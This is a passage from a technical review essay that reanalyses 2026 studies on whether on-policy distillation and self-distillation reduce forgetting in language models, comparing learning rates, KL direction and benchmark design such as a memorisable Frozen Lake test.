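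Here start(y) is the starting model's probability for the answer, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity that reinforcement learning maximises can be rewritten as:

average reward − β · KL(student ‖ start) = −β · KL(student ‖ ideal) + β · log Z

Training can't change Z, so maximising the left side means minimising the reverse KL from the student to the ideal model. Minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate probability on a few main choices, so one might expect the student to lose old behaviour as it learns new behaviour.

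*Retaining by Doing* uses a simulation to explain why this need not happen. Answers are points on a line, and the ideal distribution has one peak at −3 for old abilities, which holds three quarters of the probability, and another at 3.5 for the new task. A model with a single peak has to leave the old position to reach the new one. When its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

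A language model has many behaviours, so the researchers also tried a model with two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. Under reverse KL, the second peak moved to 3.5 and the first barely moved. Under forward KL, the second peak stretched towards 3.5 and then took probability from the first peak, which lost 0.12 of its overlap.

The simulation helps illustrate the idea but is weak evidence about whether the source of the training text affects forgetting. The forward-KL model trained only on samples from the new peak, while the reverse-KL model trained on its own samples, which came from both peaks. The forward-KL model forgot at a learning rate of 0.15 and failed to learn the new peak at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL. The paper reports no rate in between for the two-peak model. The reverse-KL model also began to forget when the second peak had to move 4 to 6 units instead of 3.

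The picture also differs from a real model because it puts old and new behaviour on one line, where they share a fixed total probability. In a real model, an IFEval prompt and a Countdown prompt each have their own distribution over answers, so learning one task need not take probability from the other. The tasks affect each other only through the weights they share.

### Held-out scores after self-distillation

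Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has a correct answer in its prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. Each cell below gives the target-task score, then the IFEval score, in per cent.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
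|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1, 74.3 | 42.9, 74.3 | 30.1, 74.3 |
| SFT | 66.2, 35.3 | 63.2, 49.8 | 35.5, 56.6 |
| SFT, then distillation from the starting model | 66.0, 52.9 | 63.1, 59.1 | 35.6, 67.6 |
| DFT | 54.8, 60.4 | 64.2, 60.2 | 36.2, 74.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2, 66.8 | 70.6, 71.9 | 40.2, 72.3 |

The third row shows results for the repair method that Thinking Machines tried on its document assistant. DFT trains on fixed examples but reweights them to imitate on-policy training. SDFT has the best target score on all three tasks and the best IFEval score on two of them.

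SDFT still caused some forgetting. After chemistry training, the average over six held-out benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point, but IFEval fell by 7.5. Joshi and colleagues later trained the same model on chemistry with SDFT, and IFEval fell by 15.6 points. The loss therefore depends heavily on the settings.

SFT and SDFT also use different teachers. For chemistry, GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers, while SDFT's teacher was the student's own model with such an answer in its prompt. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.68 for this teacher and 1.26 for the model trained with SFT. Matching the self-teacher therefore requires a smaller change, which might reduce forgetting whichever model writes the training text.

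To separate the two, the paper also tests students trained on stored text from the same self-teacher. These students did worse than SDFT at tool use, but the paper compares them only on the new task. It doesn't report their IFEval scores, which would have been more useful here than any score in the table.

Two more details weaken the case. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in practice, although according to the two-peak argument it is reverse KL that preserves old abilities. They also chose each method's settings by its validation score on the target task. Joshi and colleagues found that choosing settings this way tends to cause more forgetting than necessary, so SFT could perhaps retain more than the table suggests.

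*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* comes closer to a comparison with a single teacher. Its SFT model and SDPO both began with the same self-teacher, the starting model with feedback in its prompt. These are the separate held-out scores after training on coding problems:

| Method | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
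| SFT on the self-teacher's answers | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 |
| GRPO | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 |
| SDPO | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 |

With a teacher this close to the student, off-policy training barely lowered IFEval scores. Every method lowered Arena-Hard scores, but the on-policy methods lowered them less, especially in creative writing. Even so, SDPO's drop was more than half as large as SFT's.

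In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tracked IFEval scores while Qwen3-1.7B students learned the grid game from a copy of the same model with advice in its prompt. The on-policy student stayed close to its starting score, while the off-policy student's score clearly declined. The on-policy student also won more games throughout, so it did not keep its score by learning less.

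Both students had the same kind of teacher, which is an advantage over the comparison between SDFT and SFT. But the on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, as in Ye and colleagues' work on context distillation. Either the source of the training outputs or the direction of the KL could therefore explain the decline. Dong and colleagues show the result only as smoothed curves, which join two rounds of 20 training steps and omit the stretches where game scores had levelled off.

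### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz and colleagues separated these pairings by training students with every combination of text source (the student's own or the teacher's), KL direction (forward or reverse) and learning rate (0.00001 or 0.00005). The main student was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The teachers were 8B Llama models, each already trained on one of three tasks: medical questions, science questions, or Countdown with three numbers. Every student trained for 150 steps.

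After training, the students were tested on seven held-out benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, HumanEval, and tests of truthfulness, emotional understanding, social bias and toxic language. At the lower learning rate, the mean held-out score changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Each range includes students trained on their own outputs (on-policy) and on off-policy text, with both directions of KL divergence.

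With forward KL, target accuracy averaged 71 to 73 per cent whatever the text source and learning rate, so the students trained at the higher rate forgot a good deal without doing better on the target task. The best on-policy combination averaged 72 per cent and the best off-policy one 73.

More closely spaced learning rates on Countdown gave the same result. Held-out scores got steadily worse as the rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.00006. At equal rates, the off-policy students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison, contrary to the usual claim that training on the student's own outputs reduces forgetting.

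Adam, the optimiser most of these studies use in some form, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the size of each step, while doubling every gradient barely changes it. At the lower learning rate, 85 to 90 per cent of the weights ended within a millionth of their starting values, compared with 52 to 60 per cent at the higher rate. Most of the forgetting happened in the first 50 steps.

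The direction of KL mattered more for learning the task. Write P for the teacher's probability and Q for the student's, as before. The gradient, which determines how strongly a training step pushes down the student's raw score for token x, is:

forward KL: Q(x) − P(x)

reverse KL: Q(x) · [ log( Q(x) / P(x) ) − reverse KL ]

In the grid game, student A steps left into the hole with probability 0.30, while the teacher's probability is 0.01. The push against "left" is 0.29 under forward KL and 0.79 under reverse KL. If the teacher's probability were 0.0001 instead, the forward push would rise only to 0.30, and it can never exceed 1. The reverse push has no upper limit and would rise to about 1.76.

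The gradient of reverse KL vanishes for tokens the student gives almost no probability, even if the teacher favours them. Reverse KL therefore depends much more than forward KL on which partial answers the student sees in training. At the lower learning rate, students trained on medical questions with reverse KL reached 69.3 per cent when they trained on their own text but only 5.7 per cent when they trained on the teacher's. Someone who tested only reverse KL would conclude that students need on-policy text to learn the task, but off-policy students did well with forward KL.

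Piskorz and colleagues also tried text from a mixture of the two models. They gave each token a weight and scaled the weights to sum to one:

weight(x) = Q(x)^((1 + λ)/2) · P(x)^((1 − λ)/2)

At λ = −1 the sampling distribution is the teacher's, and at λ = 1 it is the student's. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. At λ = 0 each token gets 0.5. At λ = 2, which exaggerates the student's preference, the probabilities are about 0.06 and 0.94. Changing λ had little effect on forgetting compared with changing the learning rate. If on-policy text protected old abilities, held-out scores should have risen steadily with λ.

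The result held when training used one sampled token at each position instead of the whole vocabulary, and when training ran without limiting the size of the gradients. It also held with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student, where mean held-out scores rose slightly at the lower rate and fell at the higher one. In a maths experiment with answers about 620 tokens long, the held-out mean stayed near 41.4 per cent at the lower rate and fell to between 33.7 and 35.9 per cent at the higher one. That experiment had only one run per combination.

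On-policy text did help with transfer. The researchers tested the students trained on three-number Countdown on a harder four-number version, without further training. Students trained at the lower rate on mostly their own text scored 10 to 15 per cent higher than those trained on mostly the teacher's, under both directions of KL. Shenfeld and colleagues' SDFT students had a similar advantage when they learned facts about recent disasters. They answered 98 per cent of indirect questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent after SFT. Neither difference would have shown up in an IFEval score.

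On-policy training can also preserve a student's existing habit if the teacher still gives that habit high probability in the student's own text. In a separate experiment, Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish while it taught science to a student that normally answered in English. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English, while nearly all the others switched to Spanish. When the teacher is given an English answer to continue, it still assigns high probability to English words, so reverse KL puts little pressure on the student to switch.

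The study's two main limits are that its students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and that its main teachers were separate, larger models trained on the task. In context distillation, the teacher is usually the student's own model with extra text. The benchmark samples were also small. With 200 IFEval prompts, the standard error of one student's score can reach 3.5 points, so the mean over seven benchmarks and repeated seeds is stronger evidence than any IFEval score.

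### Two on-policy methods with different amounts of forgetting

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares SDPO with GRPO. Both train on the student's own answers, so if on-policy text were enough to prevent forgetting, neither method should cause it. But GRPO uses one reward for each whole answer, while SDPO gives the student a target distribution at every token.

Training on maths alone raised the score on AIME problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent with SDPO, using a frozen teacher, and to 44.7 per cent with GRPO. The average on tests outside maths fell by 0.9 points with SDPO and rose by 1.7 with GRPO. This pattern varied with the training task. After training on science, the SDPO model scored 89.8 per cent on a set of logic puzzles, and the GRPO model scored 87.4.

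Training one model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn made the difference much clearer. By the end, the frozen-teacher version of SDPO had fallen back to 34.4 per cent on maths. It scored 9.9 per cent on tool use, far below its 48.9 per cent before any training. In another version, the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at each update. That model's scores collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. The GRPO model finished above the starting model in every category.

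Wang and colleagues explain SDPO's extra drift mathematically. Of all the models that succeed equally often at a task, the one closest to the starting model keeps the same relative probabilities among successful answers. A teacher that has seen a particular solution may change those probabilities, and the student then drifts further without succeeding more often, like the digit network that always answers "8". A reward for success alone does not favour one correct answer over another. The theorem establishes extra drift, which implies extra forgetting only if drift causes forgetting. Later experiments found that link to be weaker than *RL's Razor* suggested. The measurements fit the explanation, since SDPO changed the weights and the answers more than GRPO did.

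Averaging the maths-trained SDPO weights with the starting weights, after keeping only the main directions of change, reversed some of the forgetting. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 74.5 to 79.4 per cent, close to the original 81.6, while accuracy on AIME fell from 56.4 to 50.2.

These results conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment on learning in sequence. They trained a model with SDFT on their three tasks one after another, and it kept its earlier skills while the SFT model lost them. SDFT and SDPO are both on-policy self-distillation, but SDFT's teacher received a worked answer chosen for each question, whereas SDPO's received feedback or one of the student's own successful attempts. The tasks and models also differed. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results when the teacher followed the student gradually, but Wang and colleagues found that a teacher that moved 5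 per cent of the way towards the student at each update was often the worst choice. The use of on-policy text can't explain the conflicting results, because both methods use it.

### How both sides can have measured correctly

Most of the comparisons that favour on-policy training changed several things together:

| Comparison | What changed along with the source of the text |
|---|---|
| *Retaining by Doing*: GRPO and SFT | The author of the text, and a reward per answer instead of a target at every token |
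| Shenfeld and colleagues: SDFT and SFT | The teacher, and whole distributions instead of single tokens |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*: SDPO and SFT | Whole distributions instead of single tokens, and a teacher that changes during training |
| Dong and colleagues: on-policy and off-policy distillation | The direction of KL |
| Piskorz and colleagues: matched pairs | Only the randomness used when sampling text, which they also tested separately |

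The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. *Retaining by Doing* trained its two small models at 0.0001. Piskorz and colleagues used the same two models as students and found heavy forgetting at half that rate, regardless of who wrote the training text, and almost none at a tenth of it. The small SFT models were therefore trained at a rate that would probably have made distilled students forget a lot, whatever the source of the text.

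*Retaining by Doing* tested the lower learning rate, 0.00001, for SFT on the starting model's own answers. Forgetting decreased, but so did the gain, even after ten passes through the data. The paper interpreted this as a trade-off built into SFT. Piskorz and colleagues' forward-KL students avoided the trade-off. Joshi and colleagues also avoided it when they used a lower learning rate and smaller batches to repeat the experiment that trains an 8B Llama model on MMLU. The trade-off may depend on the batch size and on how much information the training text carries.

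A learning rate that is safe for one model can cause forgetting in another. *Retaining by Doing* reports a rate of 0.000005 for its 8B models, half the rate that did no harm to Piskorz and colleagues' student models. Yet its 8B Llama model lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU.

The learning rate also doesn't easily explain why GRPO forgot so little. The paper lists one rate for each model size and no separate one for reinforcement learning. If GRPO used the same rate, something else must have kept its drift small. A good candidate is that GRPO gets less information from each answer. It gets one reward per answer, while SFT and distillation set a target at every token. When all five answers to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from them. After training on Countdown, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL divergence from the starting model of 71 with GRPO and 797 with SFT on its own earlier answers.

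This would reconcile the main results. Reinforcement learning could forget less than SFT because its updates change the model less, as the GRPO experiments suggest. On-policy distillation would not have this advantage because it sets a target at every token. It could then forget as much as off-policy distillation at the same learning rate, as Piskorz and colleagues found, and more than GRPO, as Wang and colleagues found.

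SFT on answers that the student rewrote before each pass caused little forgetting, even though it also sets a target at every token. Perhaps fitting these answers requires smaller changes to the student, because it already gives them high probability. If so, on-policy text reduces forgetting when it keeps the targets close to the student's own predictions, but not when a teacher with very different predictions corrects that text at every token.

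Forgetting also depends on the teacher. In the earlier experiments on distillation from RL teachers, on-policy maths students lost accuracy on competition problems when their teachers had lost it. SDFT's teacher is the starting model with an answer in its prompt, so it has forgotten little or nothing. Comparing SDFT with SFT on GPT-4o's answers therefore can't separate the effect of this teacher from the effect of training on the student's own outputs.

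On present evidence, a developer who distils a larger model into a small one should try a lower learning rate with forward KL and stored text before trying on-policy training. No one has run an equally careful comparison for self-distillation in models of 7 billion parameters or more, so it is unclear whether the same advice applies there. Shenfeld and colleagues estimate that SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the running time.

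### An experiment that could decide it

The missing experiment would use one frozen teacher (the starting model with advice or a worked answer in its prompt) and a student of at least 7 billion parameters. It would compare students trained on three kinds of text: answers the student generates during training, a fixed set of answers from the starting model, and answers from the teacher. It would test each kind with both forward and reverse KL divergence and at least five learning rates, keeping the prompts, batch size and number of steps the same throughout.

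The researchers would then plot each student's drop against its gain, with a separate curve for each kind of text. If on-policy text protects old abilities, its curve should show a smaller drop at every level of gain. If the learning rate matters instead, the curves should coincide, with the largest drops on each at high learning rates. The middle group, trained on the starting model's stored answers, would show whether the text has to be generated during training or only has to resemble the student's own.

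Training with GRPO on the same prompts would test the explanation based on the amount of instruction, as would a version of on-policy distillation that averages the teacher's corrections into one number per answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* includes such a version of SDPO. On the coding task, that version beat GRPO but did less well than full SDPO. If it also forgets less than full SDPO, the density of the targets is a likely cause.

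The number of seeds needed depends on how much forgetting varies between runs. If the drop has a standard deviation of 2 points, a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups requires 2 × (3.24 × 2/3)² = 9.3 seeds per group, which rounds up to ten. Testing two kinds of text, one direction of KL and five learning rates would therefore take 100 runs. Fewer runs would be enough if the researchers compared whole curves instead of single points.

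It would take much less work to run IFEval and the other five benchmarks on the students that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on stored text from SDFT's own teacher. If those students kept their scores as well as the SDFT students did, most of SDFT's advantage in retention would come from its teacher.

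## A published result read from start to finish

Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* in February 2026. They test each student on its target task and on IFEval, compare on-policy with off-policy training, and report some error bars. They conclude that on-policy training teaches the task better and causes less forgetting. Most of their IFEval evidence on forgetting comes from one small model and one game.

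### From solved problems to a page of advice

The model attempts a maths problem or plays a game, then rereads its attempt and writes down a few general lessons. It never sees the correct answers to the maths problems, but in the game it does see what each move led to. The lessons from successive problems are collected into a page of advice. Ye and colleagues ran this process ten times over 30 problems and kept every intermediate version, which gave them 300 pages.

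Qwen3-8B solved 75.1 per cent of a set of maths problems with no help. Its score fell to 70.5 per cent when the prompt included its raw attempts, and rose to 77.4 per cent when the prompt included the extracted lessons instead.

A frozen copy of the starting model then serves as the teacher for distillation. The student trains for 50 steps, each on 128 problems or games. The on-policy and off-policy students differ both in which model generates the training text and in the direction of the KL divergence.

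The three target tasks are competition-style maths, the 3×3 grid game called Frozen Lake, and Sokoban on a 6×6 board with one box. The maths test has 1,000 problems and each game test has 128 games. In separate experiments, Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for answering medical questions and for recognising offensive text.

### Three pages picked at random

The first set of results is based on three pages of advice drawn at random. The scores are percentages, and the IFEval column, headed "Out-of-Distribution", gives prompt-level strict accuracy.

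| Task and model | Method | Target task | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 6.3 | 67.3 |
| | Advice in prompt, no training | 20.2 ± 2.2 | |
| | Off-policy | 22.9 ± 4.0 | 65.1 ± 0.5 |
| | On-policy | 26.5 ± 6.4 | 67.1 ± 0.5 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Before training | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| | Advice in prompt, no training | 77.6 ± 1.1 | |
| | Off-policy | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 81.2 ± 0.2 |
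| | On-policy | 79.7 ± 0.5 | 81.7 ± 0.4 |

The caption doesn't define the ±. It probably describes variation between the three pages, because the model with advice in its prompt has a ± although nobody trained it, and the starting model, which got no advice, has none. For the students, the ± also includes any randomness from each training run.

Varying the page supports a general claim about context distillation better than running three seeds on one page would. However, these figures don't show how much of the 6.4-point spread in game accuracy comes from the quality of the advice and how much from randomness in training.

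The caption also doesn't say whether the ± is a standard deviation or a standard error. If it is a standard deviation over three runs, the IFEval difference on Frozen Lake works out as follows, with 2.78 as the t multiplier for two groups of three:

standard error of the difference = √(0.5² + 0.5²) / √3 = 0.41

95% interval = 2.0 ± 2.78 × 0.41 = 0.9 to 3.1 points

The gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. But if the ± is already a standard error, the interval extends from almost exactly 0 to 4.0, and the evidence is borderline.

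The same calculation for game accuracy gives a difference of 3.6 points with an interval from −8.5 to +15.7, so the on-policy students may play better, worse or no differently. Other research doesn't settle which method teaches more. On a task called Balances, off-policy training with forward KL reached 96.7 per cent and on-policy training with reverse KL reached 9.1 per cent, according to *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026).

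On maths the pattern is reversed. The on-policy students lead by 1.2 points in accuracy, and the range allowing for variation between runs (0.1 to 2.3) just excludes zero. Their 0.5-point lead on IFEval amounts to fewer than three prompts, and its range (−0.2 to 1.2) includes zero. Neither method shows any real forgetting here, so on-policy training had little to prevent.

So the claim about forgetting depends on Frozen Lake, where the 2-point gap equals about 11 of IFEval's 541 prompts. The interval above accounts for variation between pages of advice but not between prompts. To include variation between prompts, we would need to know how often the two kinds of student disagree. For a single pair of students, the interval around a 2-point gap would exclude zero only if they disagreed on no more than about 30 prompts. Averaging over three students of each kind raises that limit somewhat,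 but the averages in the table aren't enough to calculate the error.

The comparison with the starting model is slightly more conclusive. Over the three runs, the off-policy mean has a 95 per cent interval of 63.9 to 66.3, which is below the starting model's score of 67.3. The on-policy interval, 65.9 to 68.3, includes 67.3, so it is compatible with no loss or with a loss of up to 1.4 points.

### One page chosen for its score

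For the second set of results, Ye and colleagues scored the candidate pages of advice on separate validation problems and distilled the best one. This sensibly kept the test problems out of the choice.

| Task and model | Method | Target task | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 6.3 | 67.3 |
| | Advice in prompt, no training | 31.4 | |
| | Off-policy | 35.2 | 65.4 |
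| | On-policy | 38.3 | 66.7 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Before training | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| | Advice in prompt, no training | 79.0 | |
| | Off-policy | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| | On-policy | 80.9 | 80.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Before training | 9.4 | 82.8 |
| | Advice in prompt, no training | 48.4 | |
| | Off-policy | 51.6 | 82.3 |
| | On-policy | 53.9 | 82.4 |

None of these scores has a ±. It helps to turn the percentages back into counts:

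| Task | On-policy lead on the target task | On-policy lead on IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 4 games of 128 | 7 prompts of 541 |
| Maths | 14 problems of 1,000 | 2 prompts |
| Sokoban | 3 games of 128 | 1 prompt |

A difference of one or two prompts is too small to support a conclusion about forgetting. The seven-prompt difference on Frozen Lake is at least consistent with the earlier result. Across both tables, the on-policy student has the higher IFEval score in all five comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, this would happen one time in 32. But the comparisons share starting models and tasks, so they are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

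Only the Frozen Lake students forgot noticeably. This may be because they used the smallest model, but they may also have had the highest learning rate. Ye and colleagues searched rates between 0.000001 and 0.000005 but didn't list the rate behind each score. In the same group's follow-up paper, Dong and colleagues list 0.000005 for this model on Frozen Lake and 0.000001 for the Sokoban model. If the first paper's search ended with the same rates, the Frozen Lake students were trained at five times the rate of the Sokoban students. The off-policy and on-policy students could also have had different rates from each other.

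### Picking checkpoints by test accuracy

Ye and colleagues saved a checkpoint every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. With 25 checkpoints per run, the highest score can owe a good deal to luck. Suppose ten of the checkpoints play equally well and their measured scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be 3.1 points too high on average, which is about the size of the on-policy lead on Frozen Lake.

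Both methods benefit from this choice of checkpoint, so it doesn't obviously favour on-policy training. It does favour the students over the model with advice in its prompt, which has no checkpoints to choose from. Ye and colleagues observe that students can outperform that model and suggest that the extra training problems help. In a follow-up to that work, Dong and colleagues used the final checkpoint, averaged over ten random seeds, and also found that a student did better. Qwen3-1.7B won 23.8 per cent of Frozen Lake games with advice in its prompt and 31.1 per cent after distillation.

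The effect on IFEval is less direct. Nobody chose a checkpoint for its IFEval score, but an early checkpoint has had less time to forget than a late one. If, for example, the on-policy student peaked at step 20 and the off-policy student at step 48, part of the IFEval gap would come from the difference in training length. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the off-policy student declined over the course of training in the follow-up paper.

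A partial rerun shows how much the reported gains depend on such choices. For *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues built on the released code and used the same data splits. For the Llama models they also used the same system prompts. They averaged the last three checkpoints of a 100-step run, where Ye and colleagues had averaged the three best of a 50-step run. These are on-policy results, in per cent:

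| Model and system prompt | Ye and colleagues, before → after | Wang and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 → 76.7 | 65.8 → 77.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 → 76.3 | 60.0 → 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 → 79.6 | 74.1 → 75.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 → 83.1 | 60.8 → 73.8 |

The medical gains hold up well in the rerun. The safety gains shrink, most of all for the 3B model, whose gain falls from 52 points to 13. More than half of that difference existed before training, since the two groups' scores for the same untrained model are 30 points apart. A small change in the prompt's layout, or in how the script extracts answers, could explain that gap. On maths, Qwen3-8B rose only from 75.8 to 77.4 in the rerun, though the advice was different. Each of these results comes from a single training seed.

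### A board small enough to memorise

Frozen Lake accuracy rose from 6.3 to 38.3 per cent on test games, which looks like evidence that the student learned to play. But the board has only nine squares. The game's original instructions, which Dong and colleagues reproduce and which both papers withheld from the model, put the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. Two holes then have seven squares to fall on:

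possible boards = (7 × 6) / 2 = 21

A test of 128 games has to repeat these boards many times, and 50 training steps of 128 games each would cover practically all of them. If this reading is right, the test contains no new items, and a student could score 100 per cent on every winnable board by memorising them.

It wouldn't even need to do that much. Consider a student that ignores the board and always goes right, right, down, down. It crosses three squares on the way to the goal, so it wins whenever both holes are among the other four:

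boards this route wins = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6, or 29 per cent of 21

If the game leaves out the two boards with no safe route, the fixed route wins 6 games in 19, or 32 per cent. The students distilled from random pages averaged 22.9 and 26.5. The best one won 49 games of 128, while the fixed route would win about 40, give or take 5. That student's checkpoint was the luckiest of 25. The fixed route also resembles the advice to go right and then down.

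This doesn't prove that the students play that way. The count also depends on a fixed start, and *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes a version of the game in which the player can start in any corner. If the goal could be on any other square, there would be 4 × 8 × 21 = 672 boards. A fixed route would then do much worse, but 6,400 training games could still cover nearly all the boards unless someone had deliberately kept the test boards out of training.

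A small model can do better than the fixed route. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, a student of the same size won 73.4 per cent of games after learning from a 4B teacher with clearer advice. It is still not known whether the student was using the board it was given or had memorised 21 boards.

The other two tasks are better tests of whether the student can solve new items. A 6×6 Sokoban board has far more possible layouts, and the maths test uses problems kept out of training. The rise on Sokoban from 9.4 to 53.9 per cent is far too large to be a checkpoint effect, and Wang and colleagues got a similar rise, from 5.5 to 51.8. But none of the three tasks has a harder or altered variant, so the results provide little evidence about transfer beyond the kind of problem the student practised on. The IFEval column can't provide that evidence either, despite its heading.

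### From safety prompts to medical questions

In another test of forgetting, Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then tested each student on medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original medical accuracy, while the off-policy student ended about 4 points lower.

They also call the medical test out-of-distribution, but unlike IFEval it keeps much of the training format and mainly changes the subject. The medical questions and the training task both ask for an explanation and a short answer between the same tags. A student that had started answering everything in that format could therefore do well on the medical test and badly on IFEval, and a student that had lost medical knowledge could keep its IFEval score. Neither test measures whether the safety behaviour transfers, which would require testing it on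 new kinds of offensive text.

The medical test has 500 questions, so a 4-point difference is 20 questions. At around 50 per cent accuracy, the unpaired standard error of that difference is 3.2 points. A paired standard error would be smaller and might well make the difference clear. VentureBeat reported that the model had "specialized without losing its broader intelligence", but one set of medical questions is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

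Wang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction. When they distilled the medical prompt into Llama-3.1-8B on-policy, the model's accuracy on the safety task fell substantially during training. On-policy training therefore did not prevent forgetting. It may still have caused less forgetting than off-policy training would have, but they could not tell because they had no off-policy student for comparison.

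The larger 7B teacher could teach the 3B student something about offensive text even without a system prompt, but the experiment did not train a student on an unprompted teacher to measure how much. *Flux-OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran that control on a different task, writing prompts for video generators. In three of four comparisons, the students did slightly better when the larger teacher had no extra text.

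### A few more runs

Some of the gaps could be filled without more training. If both methods used the same three pages of advice, as the description suggests, publishing the three pairs of scores would let readers compare the methods on each page, which would remove the effect of some pages being better than others. Publishing the IFEval results for each prompt would let readers calculate the paired error for the 2-point difference.

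The existing Frozen Lake students could also play on 4×4 boards, boards with the start and goal swapped, and boards that mark holes with another letter. The starting model should play the same games with and without the advice, to show how much there was to transfer. A scripted player that always takes the same route would show what score is possible without understanding the board. Running IFEval on the starting model with the advice in its prompt would fill the blank cells in the tables.

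New training runs would be most useful on Frozen Lake, where the forgetting appeared. Researchers could decide in advance to use one page of advice and evaluate the final checkpoint, then try each source of text with each direction of KL, as Piskorz and colleagues did, at a single learning rate. Five seeds for each of the four combinations would require 20 runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which should be enough to confirm or refute a 2-point IFEval gap if the spread between runs is about half a point.

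It would not settle which method teaches the game better. Given the spread in the published scores, detecting a 3.6-point difference in game accuracy would take about 47 runs per method, so it makes more sense to use the same pages for both methods and have each student play many more games. Ye told VentureBeat that about eight A100 GPUs are enough to reproduce the experiments, which is within reach of a university group.
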